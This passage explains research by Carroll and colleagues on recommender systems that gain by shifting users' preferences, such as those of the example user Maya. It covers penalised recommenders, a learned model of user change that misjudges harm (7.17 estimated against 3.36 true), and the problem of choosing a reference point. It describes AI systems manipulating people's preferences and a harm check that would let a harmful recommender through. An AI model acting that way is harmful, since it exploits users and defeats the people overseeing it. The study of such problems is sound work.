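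A real company wouldn't know how its users change, so the researchers repeated the test with a model of user change trained on 7,500 simulated histories. A penalised recommender trained with that model reached a true sum of 15.52, almost as high as with perfect knowledge. The model was less reliable for assessing harm. Its estimate of the sum for an unpenalised recommender was 7.17, but the true sum was 3.36. The estimates still ranked the recommenders in the right order, but a company that used them to release anything scoring above 7 would have released a harmful recommender.

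The researchers also designed the simulation so that a recommender could gain by shifting preferences, and they warn that real people may change in more complicated ways. The method also relies on an assumption about how preferences lead to choices. If Maya impulsively watches strangers argue, the method may treat that as a preference worth protecting. It therefore targets induced shifts and leaves much of the proxy gap in place.

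The choice of reference point is harder to fix with better data. Using people's initial preferences can lock them in, and if the company starts measuring after years of recommendations, those preferences already include the old system's influence. Random recommendations allow preferences to change somewhat, but people don't naturally watch videos at random. They also reflect whatever is in the library, so if most of the videos are about gaming, the "natural" Maya will see mostly gaming videos. Ideally, Carroll and colleagues would compare users with the people they would become if they could consider everything available and fully control how their preferences developed, but no company can collect data on such people.

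Any list of safe changes will also leave out some good ones, such as a new taste for folk music that Maya is glad to have. Carroll and colleagues accept this limitation and suggest treating a large departure as a reason to investigate. The company could then ask Maya about the change. The company could also test its forecasts by giving the new recommender to a small random group and comparing their later choices with the predictions. This would show whether the model predicts behaviour well, but the company would still be estimating the preferences behind that behaviour.
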